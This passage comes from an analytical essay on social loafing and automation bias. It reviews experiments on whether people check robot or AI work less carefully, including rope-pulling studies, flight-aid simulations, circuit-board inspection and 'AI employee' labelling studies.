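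Agreement between the robots mattered much more. When both suggested the same alternative, students switched 54% of the time, compared with 22% for a robot's suggestion on its own. When the robots disagreed with the student and with each other, nobody switched.

The second experiment tested the black sheep effect with 72 students, who dealt with one robot at a time. A competent robot was right on 90% of the rounds and a less competent one on 70%. The effect appeared in the ratings, as students judged a less competent Psyc Bot to be less intelligent and less trustworthy than a less competent Eng Bot. They also sat further from the less competent Psyc Bot (151 centimetres, compared with 134 for the less competent Eng Bot).

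In the game, however, students switched to Eng Bot's answers less often when it was less competent, while Psyc Bot's competence made no significant difference. So students were harsher about the weak robot from their own university, but they were not measurably more cautious about taking its advice.

If that pattern is real, it is a problem for the human check. A manager who asked these students about Psyc Bot would have heard plenty of criticism and might have concluded that they were watching it carefully. The pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire message had also described themselves as more careful than they were.

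These findings are open to doubt for several reasons. Students never learned which answers were right, so to them a less competent robot was just one that disagreed with them more often. The small sample could also explain why the difference for Psyc Bot was not significant. In their summary of results, Steain and colleagues describe students as trusting a less competent in-group robot less than an out-group one, which does not entirely match their detailed analysis.

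The labels are also a problem because Psyc Bot was the in-group robot for every student, and its algorithm supposedly drew on research into how vision works. Students might have thought such research useful for following a moving cup, whichever university it came from. A version of the study with engineering students from Cape Town would help to separate the two explanations.

The black sheep effect also may not reliably keep inspectors alert, because it may be weaker among humans than textbooks suggest. *Group Membership and Deviance Punishment* (Bonetto, Carsel and colleagues, 2023) reports six experiments in France and the United States with a total of 1,132 people. In some of them, American participants read about a fight between basketball fans and judged whichever side had started it. Overall, people were no harder on wrongdoers from their own group than on outsiders (d = −0.01, with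 a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.06). Bonetto and colleagues point out that many earlier studies were small, including one that compared two groups with only 28 people between them. Their participants judged strangers from written descriptions, so a team that works together every day could react differently.

A fairly simple experiment could test directly whether favouritism leads to weak checking. Experimenters could give every inspector the same robot with the same errors, tell half of them that it belonged to another department, and count the errors each group missed. None of the experiments above did this. The shell game came closest, and its clearest finding was that students who preferred one robot did not follow its advice more often.

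### Soldiers and machine teammates

Johnson thinks favouritism towards machines could have more serious effects in war. The theory he draws on predicts that soldiers will be especially inclined to see human qualities in a machine when their survival depends on their team's solidarity. These soldiers might come to think the machine deserves more protection and care than the human enemy, and become more likely to dehumanise the enemy and excuse excessive force.

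In a footnote, Johnson acknowledges an anonymous reviewer's counterargument that soldiers in an all-human team may also think their comrades deserve more protection than the enemy, so the machine would add nothing new. Johnson replies that putting a comrade first is less morally troubling than putting an inanimate object first. That seems right, but it is a moral objection to favouritism and does not show that soldiers would overlook the machine's mistakes.

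Protecting a machine too much and checking it too little are separate failures, and evidence of one is not evidence of the other. Johnson draws on research that includes Julie Carpenter's work on humanoid robots in bomb-disposal teams, which use the robots so that people can stay away from the bomb. A soldier who had become fond of a robot, for example, might hesitate to send it in, and so put a person in danger, but could still study every image from its camera with great care.

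When a machine recommends a target after wrongly identifying someone as an enemy, the officer might be slow to doubt it because it belongs to the officer's own team. The officer might also be less troubled by the possible harm because the person endangered appears to belong to the other side. The meta-analysis of human groups gives some reason to doubt this second effect, since it found that people favour insiders more than they harm outsiders. But the people in those experiments were not under fire, and were mostly dividing small sums of money.

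Johnson describes much of his discussion as conceptual and speculative, partly because there are few unclassified studies of soldiers working with such machines. He calls the claims about the risks of humanising machines in war "mostly anecdotal", and does not think the evidence justifies a ban on designing military AI to seem human.

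## Social loafing in human groups

An inspector with no fondness for the robot might still search less closely after the robot has done so. This follows from the argument's third premise, which is based on experiments in which people worked with other people. Many of the classic experiments involved pulling or shouting rather than checking, so it matters why people made less effort as well as how much less they made.

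Social loafing is a drop in effort, but effort is hard to see, so researchers often measure output instead. However, a group can produce less than its members could separately even when everyone tries hard. Four people carrying a sofa upstairs, for example, may get in each other's way. An experiment on loafing therefore has to separate lost effort from poor coordination.

### Ropes and shouting

The oldest data come from Max Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer who in the 1880s studied how people push and pull loads. He compared groups with individuals only as a side question. Psychologists long relied on a brief German summary from 1927 and got some details wrong. *Many Hands Make Light the Work* (Latané, Williams and Harkins, 1979) described Ringelmann as a German psychologist who never published the study. *Ringelmann rediscovered* (Kravitz and Martin, 1986) later described the original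 article, published in 1913.

In the figures psychologists usually quote, one person pulled a rope with a force of 63 kg, three people together with 160 kg and eight with 248 kg. Eight people therefore pulled with only 49% of their combined individual strength. Ringelmann attributed this to poor coordination but recognised that motivation could also play a part.

Ingham, Levinger and colleagues (1974), in *The Ringelmann Effect*, found a way to separate the two causes. They first repeated the rope-pulling with 102 students, on a wooden frame with footrests to prevent slipping. They then tested another 36 students, each standing at the front of the rope with five assistants posing as students behind them. Everyone wore a blindfold, supposedly because the experiment was about visual feedback. The assistants did not pull, but one of them made the rope sway by an inch or two, and there were occasional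 sounds of exertion. None of the students became suspicious. Force still dropped, and bad coordination could not explain the drop because only one person was pulling.

One weakness remained, because students who were resting could see the others standing around and so knew that a person who pulled alone had an audience, while a person who pulled with everyone else did not. Perhaps the audience made students pull harder when alone, and pulling in a group did not reduce their effort.

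Latané and colleagues dealt with this by having 36 men in blindfolds and headphones shout as loudly as they could. The headphones played a recording of six people shouting, so the men could not hear themselves or each other. On some trials, the experimenters told one man that others would shout with him, but told everyone else that he would shout alone. The audience stayed the same size throughout.

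The table gives output per person as a share of what people produced alone. In an "imagined" group, only one person was really working.

| Study and task | Group size | Real group | Imagined group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingham and colleagues, rope | 2 | 91% | 90% |
| Ingham and colleagues, rope | 3 | 82% | 85% |
| Ingham and colleagues, rope | 6 | 78% | 86% |
| Latané and colleagues, shouting | 2 | 66% | 82% |
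| Latané and colleagues, shouting | 6 | 36% | 74% |

The shortfall in an imagined group is due to loafing, and any further shortfall in a real group comes from poor coordination, such as shouts partly cancelling each other out or people peaking at different moments. Latané and colleagues concluded that loafing caused half of the loss in shouting. That is about right for pairs, where loafing explains 18 of the 34 percentage points lost, but a little high for groups of six, where it explains 26 of 64. In rope pulling, loafing seems to explain most of the loss, although Ingham and colleagues warned that small differences in procedure rule out a strict comparison between their two studies.

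Most of the drop came with the first one or two partners, and in the rope-pulling task there was no further decline in imagined groups of more than three. Loafing could therefore occur even when an inspector shares a job with a single robot, if robots count as partners at all.

These numbers may overstate how much people would loaf on a production line. The same people worked both alone and in groups, and Latané and colleagues suggested that the men may have saved their strength for the solo shouts, when the experimenters could tell how loud each man was. That would still count as loafing, but an inspector who spends the whole day checking boards behind a robot has no solo work to save strength for.

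### When people loaf

A 1993 meta-analysis of 78 studies by Steven Karau and Kipling Williams found an average effect of d = 0.44, which means that a person working alone would try harder than a person working in a group about 62% of the time. This moderate effect is somewhat larger than the d = 0.32 for favouring one's own group in experiments on cooperation.

The average hides a lot of variation. As Cymek and colleagues summarise the meta-analysis, people loaf more under these conditions:

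- Nobody can judge what each person contributed. *Identifiability* is the degree to which others can tell one person's contribution apart from the group's and judge it, and low identifiability is closely associated with loafing.
- They expect their partner to do well.
- Their contribution duplicates someone else's.
- The task seems to have little value.

A double check can easily meet all four conditions. The inspector repeats work that a good partner has already done, the boards are dull, and if a bad one gets through, the customer's complaint may not show who should have caught it. But if the factory stamps every board with the inspector's initials, each inspector's work is much more identifiable, even though the job is otherwise the same.

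### Why effort depends on the partner

Karau and Williams explained this pattern with the *collective effort model*. It extends *expectancy-value theory*, according to which people try harder when they expect their effort to bring them something they want. In a group, that depends on three things:

1. *Expectancy*: does my effort make a difference to the group's result?
2. *Instrumentality*: does the group's result bring about an outcome for me?
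3. *Value*: how much do I want that outcome, compared with what the effort costs me?

A simple version of the model multiplies expectancy, instrumentality and the value of the outcome, then subtracts the effort required. If any of the first three is zero, there is no reason to try. For example, a worker may be sure that a careful search will find the fault and may badly want the bonus, but has no reason to search carefully if the bonus always goes to the manager.

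Suppose a batch of boards contains one fault, and a careful search finds it 80% of the time. For simplicity, we assume that a checker who doesn't search carefully finds nothing. If the fault is found, the checkers have a 50% chance of a £20 bonus each, which the company pays only in good quarters. Searching carefully is tedious, and the second checker would pay £1 to avoid it.

A careful search by the second checker matters only if the first checker missed the fault. If the first checker finds half of all faults, expectancy is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

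| First checker | Expectancy | Expected bonus from searching | After the £1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (working alone) | 0.80 | £8.00 | £7.00 |
| Finds 50% of faults | 0.40 | £4.00 | £3.00 |
| Finds 95% of faults | 0.04 | £0.40 | −£0.60 |

The second checker's skill and desire for the bonus are the same in every row, but a careful search is no longer worth the effort once the first checker finds more than 87.5% of faults. In the model, the second checker tries less because of *dispensability*, a person's belief that the group will succeed or fail whether or not they try.

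The second checker can be right that a careful search isn't worth their own effort, yet skipping it can be bad for the factory. If a missed fault costs the company £500, a careful second search after an excellent first checker saves the company £20 on average. By skipping the search, the second checker avoids tedium they value at £1, and the company loses that £20 saving.

In the meta-analysis, people loafed more with a good partner than with a poor one, which fits the collective effort model better than another explanation Latané and colleagues suggested. They proposed that people slacken because they suspect the others of being lazy or incompetent and see no reason to work hard for them. That may happen in some groups, but this explanation predicts more loafing with a poor partner.

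Most people don't do this arithmetic, and they may not notice that they are trying less. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, notes that research has not settled whether loafing is conscious. A warning might help people who loaf without realising it, but deliberate loafers already know they are trying less.

*Free riding*, a related idea from economics, means taking a share of what a group produces while leaving others to do the work. If eight people all pull a rope at 85% of their strength, they are all loafing, but none of them is free riding. A resident who enjoys a street lamp the neighbours paid for is free riding, but isn't loafing if they wouldn't have bought a lamp when living alone. The two overlap when someone tries less because a partner will probably do the job, as in the last row of the table. *Redundancy and Reliability*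 shows that free riding can make a system less reliable even though it has more back-ups.

### When groups raise effort

The oldest exception is *social facilitation*, in which people perform simple, well-practised tasks better when others are present. This is consistent with the shouting experiments, which kept the number of people in the room the same and varied how many of them supposedly shared the task. Being near other people can raise effort even though sharing a result with them lowers it, so an inspector might work harder with a colleague at the next bench but less hard if both check the same boards.

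In *social compensation*, people work harder than they would alone to make up for a weak partner, usually because the result matters to them. The simple version of the model above cannot quite produce this. The second checker's search is more worthwhile after a weak first checker than after a strong one, but never more worthwhile than it would be if the second checker worked alone. Compensation makes more sense when a team has a quota. If two people must inspect 100 boards by five o'clock and one manages only 30, the other has to inspect 70 instead of 50.

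In the *Köhler effect*, the weaker member of a pair keeps going for longer than they would alone. In the 1920s the German psychologist Otto Köhler had rowers lift weights alone and together, and found that weaker rowers lasted longer when they shared a bar with a somewhat stronger partner. Neither could hold up the shared bar alone, so the weaker rower was indispensable, and the pair had to stop when he gave up. In a double check, by contrast, either person can catch a fault alone, so a strong partner can make the weaker inspector feel unnecessary.

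Researchers dispute how common these gains are outside the laboratory. Hüffmeier, Hertel and colleagues, in *In field settings group members (often) show effort gains*, argue that psychologists came to see loafing as almost inevitable partly because they studied it mainly in laboratories. Members of real working groups often try harder than they would alone. Ingham and colleagues had already wondered whether an established team, such as a rowing crew, would slacken less than students who had just met. Torka, Mazei and Hüffmeier (2021), in *Together, everyone achieves more-or, less?*, extended the collective effort model to cover gains as well as losses, both measured against a person's effort when working individually.

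So whether people loaf in a team depends on the job. Loafing is most likely under the conditions that Karau and Williams identified, and the job of checking someone else's work can easily meet them.

### Two people checking the same thing

Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, argued that the motivation of human back-ups depends on how reliable they think the rest of the system is. The paper therefore questioned, for human back-ups, the traditional engineering assumption that every extra back-up makes a system safer.

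Cymek calculates that if two people each find 70% of faults and work independently, together they find 91%. Loafing has to be fairly severe to remove this advantage. If the second person's rate falls to 40%, the pair still finds 82%. If the first person's rate also falls, to 50%, the pair finds 70%, the same as one careful person. Something like this can happen when both people work at the same time. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* reports that pairs monitoring an automated system loafed so much that together they did no better than people working alone.

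Safety-critical industries have used double checks for decades, but researchers have rarely studied the practice. McMullan, Urwin and colleagues looked for quantitative studies of two-person checking outside healthcare and found nine, four of which involved proofreading.

Experiments on checks done one after the other have had mixed results. In one that Cymek describes, people spent less time on a document and missed more of its errors when a highly reliable person had already checked it, but not when the first checker was less reliable. In another, people searched ultrasonic images of a copper component for flaws. Telling some of them that the first inspector was highly experienced made no difference to how many flaws they found. The supposed expert had found only 66% of the flaws, so it was obvious that some had been missed. People seem to respond more to the errors they see a partner make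 than to the partner's reputation.

Cymek's experiments used a visual search for rare targets, modelled on reading mammograms. In each, about 20 people worked alone and 40 worked in pairs, as first or second inspectors. Cymek found no sign of loafing when the second inspectors could not see the first inspectors' marks. When they could see the marks, they spent less time on the images than the first inspectors did. But they did not find significantly fewer targets, and they raised fewer false alarms, which looks more like sensible use of a colleague's work than loafing.

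An earlier study by Cymek and Dietrich Manzey, published in 2022, found a clearer disadvantage. Participants did three tasks at once in a simulation of chemical production. One task was to check the quality of the products, either alone or as the first or second checker in a pair. The first checker's warning showed only that a product was deficient, not what the fault was or where to look for it, so the second checker had to go through all the product's measurements to confirm it.

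In one of the study's two experiments, second checkers did not see their partner's verdicts, and neither member of the pair loafed. In the other, they saw the verdicts of a partner who made almost no mistakes. These second checkers checked less and less over time, a drop in effort that Cymek describes as very large. They also missed more of the defects their partner had overlooked than people working alone did. The first checkers, who knew that someone else would see their verdicts, kept up their effort.

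The second checkers could have used the time they saved on another task that they alone were responsible for, but they put no more effort into it than before. That counts against the idea that they were just managing a heavy workload sensibly.

The difference between the two experiments is also a problem for the simplest form of the third premise. Sharing the task did not make people loaf unless they could also see, repeatedly, that their partner was nearly always right. An inspector who checks after a good robot sees much the same thing. Even when people loafed, the pairs together checked more chemicals and found more defects than people working alone, so the second check lost only part of its value.

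## Social loafing with machines

Few experiments include everything needed to test whether people put in less effort when working with a reliable machine, as they can with a reliable colleague. Experimenters need to give people the same task with and without the machine, and measure both their effort and their performance. They also need a group with a human partner, to see whether a machine has the same effect as a person.

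### Flying with a monitoring aid

The oldest relevant experiment is the flight simulation in Skitka's report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight trials of a little over eight minutes. They followed a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always right.

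Each student faced 100 events. The aid gave a correct prompt on 88, stayed silent on six and gave a wrong instruction on the other six. The table shows the average number of events each group handled correctly, with some entries calculated from the published averages.

| Type of event | Number | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gave a correct prompt | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Aid stayed silent | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
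| Aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, and students without it missed 0.18 (F = 44.32). Any button press, even of the wrong button, counted as noticing an event, so a missed event was one the student did not react to at all. The test seems to cover only 64 students, and Skitka does not explain why, but the gap is so large that this probably matters little.

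The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Nine of the 39 students in this analysis followed all six, and one followed none.

Even so, the aided group did better overall, because the benefit of the correct prompts outweighed the harm from the failures. However, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) wrote in the abstract of the journal version, *Does automation bias decision-making?*, that people without the aid outperformed people with it. That is true of the events on which the aid failed, but not of the 100 events as a whole.

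In the NASA report, Skitka also misstates the aided students' accuracy on the six silent events as 65%. They missed 2.44 of the six, so their accuracy was 59%. The 65% seems to be the rate at which students followed wrong instructions. Aviation Today's account of the journal article fits this reading, with 41% of silent events missed and an error rate of about 65% on false prompts.

The students were clearly less vigilant with the aid, but they may not have been loafing. Both groups reported trying equally hard, and the experimenters did not measure effort directly, for example by recording where students looked. The aided students followed the moving target no better than the others, so they do not seem to have put the attention they saved into steering. Nor did they think the aid was infallible. On average, they guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%.

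The best evidence for loafing comes from a questionnaire that the aided students filled in afterwards. The more they agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility, the more events they missed (r = 0.44, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) and the more wrong instructions they followed (r = 0.66). But the belief that the aid made their responses more accurate correlated almost as strongly with both errors (0.44 and 0.59). The questionnaire did not distinguish between handing responsibility to a teammate and handing it to a gadget that usually works. Some students may also have been explaining their errors to themselves after the fact.

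Suspicion seems to have helped, since students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors of both kinds (correlations of −0.35 and −0.44). Skitka's commentary at one point describes the most trusting students as making the fewest errors, but that contradicts the signs of the correlations.

### Packing gift bags with a robot

*Social Loafing with Robots* (Onnasch and Panayotidis, 2020) reports an experiment designed to look for loafing. It included human partners and presented the robot as a teammate, while the NASA experiment did neither. Participants put cotton balls of particular colours into gift bags for six minutes at a time. Some had a robot partner and others had a human one. In one condition, the two partners worked alongside each other but did the same job separately. In the other, they put their finished bags into a shared box.

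The experimenters told the teams that they were working towards a common result and would be evaluated jointly. Students who came to feel like a team with a computer in 1996 had been told something similar. The experimenters expected people to loaf with both human and robot partners, but more with the robot, because people might feel less pressure to justify themselves to a machine.

Participants filled as many bags when working in a team as when working separately, and made no more mistakes. But they reported putting in the least effort when they shared the task with the robot, a difference that Cymek and colleagues describe as a trend. Onnasch and Panayotidis suggested that counting bags might be too crude a measure, or that participants had hardly noticed they were in a team.

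The task was also unlikely to produce loafing, because every bag adds to the total however many the robot fills, whereas an inspector who finds a defect that the robot has already marked adds nothing. Participants also thought the robot performed worse than the human partner, and people usually loaf less with a weak partner. So the equal output does not show that an inspector would work just as hard behind an excellent robot.

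The self-reports are harder to interpret. People reported the least effort with the partner they thought performed worst, which dispensability does not easily explain. This result fits better with the experimenters' idea that people feel less judged by a robot. But someone who reports trying less and fills just as many bags may have found the work easier.

### Checking circuit boards after a robot

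The laboratory version of the inspection line, run by Cymek and colleagues, is a better test because the human and the robot check the same boards. Forty-two students searched 320 images of circuit boards containing 96 defects (cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults). The images were blurred except inside a small square that students moved with the mouse, so the software could record how much of each board they uncovered and how long they spent on it.

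One group worked alone. The other received boards on which a robot arm called Panda had supposedly put red marks around the defects. Panda marked every defect in the first three blocks of 80 images but missed five of the 24 defects in the last block.

Panda did not inspect anything. Before the task, students in both groups watched it move a webcam over trays of boards, and during the task it kept running behind a partition. The experimenters told the solo group that it was checking a different set of boards. This was a sensible precaution because both groups then had a robot nearby, but only one shared a task with it.

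The students did not appear to slack. Both groups uncovered around 90% of each board and sped up with practice, from about 19 seconds per image to about 11. The groups did not differ significantly in the area they searched or the time they took. On the questionnaire, both strongly agreed that they had put in a lot of effort and confirmed that they felt responsible for the task. Yet of the five defects Panda missed, students working with it found about one fewer on average than the other group (3.30 against 4.23).

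That difference is less certain than it may seem. Cymek and colleagues report a p-value of .029, meaning that a difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if the robot had no effect. This figure fits a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. Such a test is defensible because they had predicted worse performance with the robot. But a two-sided test, which also allows for the robot making people more careful, would give about .06, just above the usual cut-off of .05. With only five defects per person and about 20 people in each group, a few lucky finds could change the result.

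The comparisons of area and time also covered only the first three blocks, when Panda made no mistakes. The missed defects came in the fourth block, so it isn't certain that the groups put in equal effort when their results differed.

If the difference is real, there are several possible reasons for it besides loafing:

- Only the students working with Panda saw marks on the boards. A red circle draws the eye, and may have drawn it away from an unmarked scratch a few centimetres to the left.
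- The solo group had to find all the defects in the first three blocks themselves, so they had more practice by the time they reached the last one.
- The experimenters advertised the two conditions as separate studies, one on human-robot collaboration and one on visual inspection. Students who like robots may have signed up for the first, and they may not be equally good at spotting scratches.

The experiment did not include a comparison with human partners. The pattern was nearly the opposite in Cymek's visual search with pairs of people, where second inspectors who saw their partner's marks saved time without finding significantly fewer targets. The tasks were different, so this does not prove that people respond differently to robots and humans, but it makes it harder to assume that they respond the same way.

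Cymek and colleagues also acknowledge that their set-up was unlikely to produce much team feeling. The students sat on the other side of a partition from Panda and never had to communicate with it. Nobody asked them whether they felt like a team, so the experiment can't connect the missed defects to the first premise.

### Looking but not seeing

Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students kept moving the square over the boards but paid less attention to what appeared in it. They call this *looking but not seeing*, or inattentive processing, in which a person looks at the information they need without taking it in.

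They cite earlier research in which people working with an automated assistant opened the information that would have revealed its error but still missed the error, and afterwards did not know what the information had been. They also cite a study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens in which most pilots looked at the display showing the automatic flight system's mode but did not notice that the mode was wrong for the situation.

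If this also happens on an inspection line, a manager could easily be misled. A log of mouse movements would show that the inspector covered nine-tenths of every board and took a reasonable time over it. The inspector could honestly report working hard, as the students did, because moving the square around for 90 minutes is tiring even for someone who isn't paying attention.

Lower attention could count as social loafing, since attention is a form of effort. But Cymek and colleagues did not measure attention in the circuit-board experiment. They inferred from the defects students missed that attention had dropped, then used that drop to explain the misses. To avoid this circular reasoning, they propose recording the brain's electrical activity during the search, which can give an index of mental engagement.

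Even if researchers measured a drop in attention, loss of motivation might not be the cause. The students had seen 240 images on which Panda had marked every defect, and people may find it hard to keep looking closely for missed defects when they never find any, however motivated they are. Field studies might give a clearer picture, because students in a laboratory know that someone will analyse their behaviour, and knowing this tends to suppress loafing.

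### After a run of correct answers

Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, tried to induce loafing in experiments. They use the term *algorithmic loafing* for mindlessly following a machine's recommendations out of reluctance to think about them. Under eight conditions, 239 people made decisions in a criminal-justice setting with advice from an AI system. To induce loafing, the experimenters first showed some participants a series of correct decisions by the AI.

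When the AI was right, the condition people were in made little difference. When it was wrong, people who had seen its run of correct decisions performed poorly, while those who had only seen explanations of its decisions were better at overruling it. This resembles the circuit-board result, where the problem also appeared after a long period without errors.

However, the definition of algorithmic loafing already includes following bad advice, which makes it hard to distinguish from automation bias, and the experiment can't show that people followed the AI because they regarded it as a partner. People will also stop checking a calculator after watching it give twenty correct answers, although few think of it as a colleague.

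The collective effort model predicts that people will try less as their partner gets better. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), which examines customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, cites a finding of this kind by Dell'Acqua (2022), that workers often reduced their effort as AI tools improved, a pattern known as "falling asleep at the wheel". The same passage cites Karau and Williams for the claim that people try less when they share responsibility with technology. But their meta-analysis was about human groups, so it doesn't show whether people loaf with machines.

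### Chatbots in group work

People can share the work of thinking with a chatbot, as well as the work of checking. In *Generative AI as a Teammate*, Matussek, Wendland and Hendriks (2026) gave seven groups of four people a brainstorming and evaluation task on the chat platform Discord, with a chatbot to help. Some participants left effort to the chatbot, but most used it to extend and refine their own ideas. Matussek and colleagues concluded that AI does not inherently increase social loafing. That may well be right, but seven groups are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Brainstorming also has no single right answer that the chatbot can supply at the start, so a person's own ideas still add something.

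*Idle Minds*, a 2025 conference paper, describes a series of experiments in which the effect of AI on loafing varied with how present the AI seemed and how confident people were in their own knowledge.

If people loaf more when a machine seems more like a team member, seating it with the group should increase loafing. In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, Johnson, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three arrangements for a talking AI agent in video calls with 18 pairs of people. In the first, the agent sat at a virtual table with the pair and could speak at any time. In the second, it sat to one side until someone invited it to contribute. In the third, people had to go into a private room to consult it.

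Only the member of each pair with the stronger preferences reported less loafing when the agent sat at the table. The statistical evidence is weak. The paper gives a p-value of .046, but its test statistic (a chi-square of 5.76 with two degrees of freedom) corresponds to about .056. Loafing was also self-reported.

The pairs evaluated the agent more critically when it took part in their discussion, though politeness also pushed them to engage with it, which gave it more chances to influence them. People who consulted it privately tended to use it to support their own side, and they did not notice its attempts to persuade them because these looked like agreement. An inspector might therefore question a robot's verdict more readily in front of a colleague than alone at a screen.

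### Persistence after the AI has gone

Most of these experiments infer effort from errors or ask people about it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) measures it more directly, by whether people give up on a problem. In one experiment, 168 people worked through reading problems, and about half of them had an AI assistant. Everyone then did three final problems without help.

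People who had used the AI solved fewer of these problems than the others did (76% versus 89%, d = −0.42) and skipped more. Earlier experiments in the same paper found a similar pattern with mathematics.

Skipping a problem is good evidence of reduced effort, because a person who has tried hard and failed would usually guess. But this does not fit the definition of social loafing, because the AI was no longer available for the final problems. No partner was sharing the work, and the answer depended entirely on the person. Under the collective effort model, effort should then return to its solo level. Perhaps the AI users had learned less during practice, or perhaps unaided reading had started to seem unusually tedious. In either case, factory workers could do worse while their robot is away for repair, even if they had never thought of it as a teammate.

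Effort can also move from one part of a job to another. In Ju and Aral's experiment, participants working with an AI agent edited less text than those with a human partner, but made about 23% more edits to the images. An experimenter who counted only text edits would have seen a sharp drop in effort and missed the increase in image edits.

### Who feels responsible

People who share a task with a machine might loaf because they feel less responsible for the result. In the circuit-board experiment, however, students felt about as responsible with Panda as without it. The first study in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) fits the explanation even less well. About 300 people were asked to imagine that their work team had committed a moral failure, and those with an AI partner assigned themselves more responsibility (47.81 points out of 100) than those with a human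 partner (40.81).

People seem to find it harder to share blame with a machine than with a person. The difference is modest, and answers varied widely within each group. The comparison was between human and AI partners, so people might still feel less responsible with an AI than they would alone. Feeling guilty after an imagined failure is also different from staying careful during dull work before anything has gone wrong.

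A company can influence these feelings by how it describes the machine. *Data for "The Teammate Trap"* (Nosratabadi, 2026) describes two experiments, each with 400 people, that presented an AI system as either an analytical tool or a collaborative teammate. Participants screened companies for investment in the first and moderated online content in the second, which also varied how accountable they were for their decisions. According to the study's title, the teammate description induces social loafing, but the description of the data gives no effect sizes, so the effect may be anywhere from slight to serious.

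In a similar experiment, reported in *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (2026), Wiles, Hsu and colleagues gave 1,261 managers in finance and human resources budgets or job descriptions with deliberate errors. They attributed the same documents to an AI tool, an AI employee or a human employee. According to SUCCESS's *Why Treating AI Like an Employee Backfires at Work* (2026), the managers had 20 minutes to review up to five documents, and 813 responses were reliable enough to count.

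Across all managers, the label had no statistically significant effect on any of the main outcomes, much like the team label in the 1996 desert experiment. But it did affect the 23% of managers surveyed whose organisations already listed AI agents on their organisational or workflow charts. When the work supposedly came from an AI employee instead of an AI tool, these managers caught 16% fewer errors, which implies a fall from about 44% of the errors to 37%. They held themselves less accountable, by about 9 percentage points, and the AI more accountable, by about 8. They were also 22 percentage points more likely to request an additional review.

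The managers did less of the checking themselves and passed more of it to other people, which is closer to social loafing than most of the other results. One manager in the research said that when something goes wrong, colleagues ask why Kevin, an agent, made a mistake.

The subgroup result needs caution, however. If 23% of the 813 reliable responses came from these organisations, there were only about 60 managers for each label. Wiles and colleagues could randomise the labels but not which organisations the managers worked for. The managers with AI on the chart were more enthusiastic about AI and tended to be less senior, so something other than the charts may explain their response to the label. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), a summary from the consulting firm where several of the researchers work, gives the figure as 18% fewer errors without mentioning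 the subgroup, as though it applied to managers in general.

MIT IDE's *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, a summary from a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports that managers reviewed work most carefully when they thought a human had done it. This fits poorly with the claim that people simply carry over their habits from human teams. If the managers whose organisation chart included an AI employee had treated it like a human one, they should have caught more of its errors than they did.

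## Telling loafing apart from automation bias, complacency and reasonable reliance

The managers who caught fewer errors in work from an "AI employee" may have loafed, but they may also have trusted the work more, or hurried to reach the next document. The number of errors they missed does not show which of these happened. The same is true of an inspector who passes a scratched board because the robot did not mark the scratch.

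### Five reasons for missing a scratch

The inspector may have taken a mental short cut. No mark usually means no defect, so they accepted the robot's answer and stopped looking for other evidence. Mosier and Skitka coined the term automation bias to describe this kind of short cut, but the term also covers the behaviour itself, whatever its cause.

The inspector may instead have been busy. *Automation complacency* means monitoring a machine less than its real failure rate warrants, usually because other tasks compete for attention. In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also thought attention plays a part in automation bias, so the two overlap.

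An inspector who treats the robot as an authority may notice the faint scratch but still pass the board, deciding it must be a reflection because the robot would have marked a real scratch. A loafing inspector may not trust the robot in this way, but may try less hard because the robot shares the work.

Or the inspector may have sensibly decided to spend the effort elsewhere, for example on the hairline cracks that the robot often misses. An inspector who does this will occasionally let a scratch through but may still find more defects overall.

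Each explanation predicts that a different change would restore the search.

| Cause | What should make the inspector search for scratches again |
|---|---|
| Mental short cut | Hiding the robot's marks until the inspector has looked |
| Competing tasks | Taking the other tasks away |
| Belief in the robot's authority | Showing the inspector how often the robot is wrong |
| Social loafing | Making the inspector's own contribution identifiable and needed |
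| Sensible use of effort | Making a missed scratch more costly, or the robot worse at finding scratches |

These tests do not fully separate loafing from the other explanations. Hiding the marks could also stop loafing, since the second checkers in Cymek and Manzey's chemical task did not loaf when they could not see their partner's verdicts. A loafer might also respond to higher stakes.

There is fairly clear evidence that competing tasks can contribute to over-reliance on automation. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes experiments by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh in which people did two flight-simulation tasks by hand while an automated system handled a third, monitoring. People relied too much on the system if it was right a constant 87.5% or 56.25% of the time, but not if it switched between the two levels every ten minutes. People who had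 only the monitoring task did not over-rely on the system either. The students who checked circuit boards behind a robot also had just one task, so competing tasks can't explain the defects they missed.

### Thinking, trusting and trying

Dzindolet and colleagues call over-reliance on a machine *misuse* and under-use *disuse*. In their framework, both come from cognitive, social and motivational processes, which researchers had already blamed for poor performance in human groups.

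In the cognitive process, people take a short cut. If an aid's answer is already on the screen, they may adopt it, or at least give it too much weight, instead of working through the evidence.

The social process is trust, which in the framework depends on how good people think the aid is compared with themselves. They can misjudge both, since people tend to overrate their own ability and often expect a machine to be nearly perfect before they have worked with it. In one experiment, students about to judge 200 pictures were told that their helper, human or automated, was not perfect. They expected an automated aid to make about 14 errors and a human helper to make about 46.

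Dzindolet and colleagues explain loafing, the motivational process, with a theory much like the collective effort model. They point out that when a person works with a computer, other people can usually tell the person's work from the computer's and judge it. That removes one standard cause of loafing, but a very good machine may still make a person feel dispensable.

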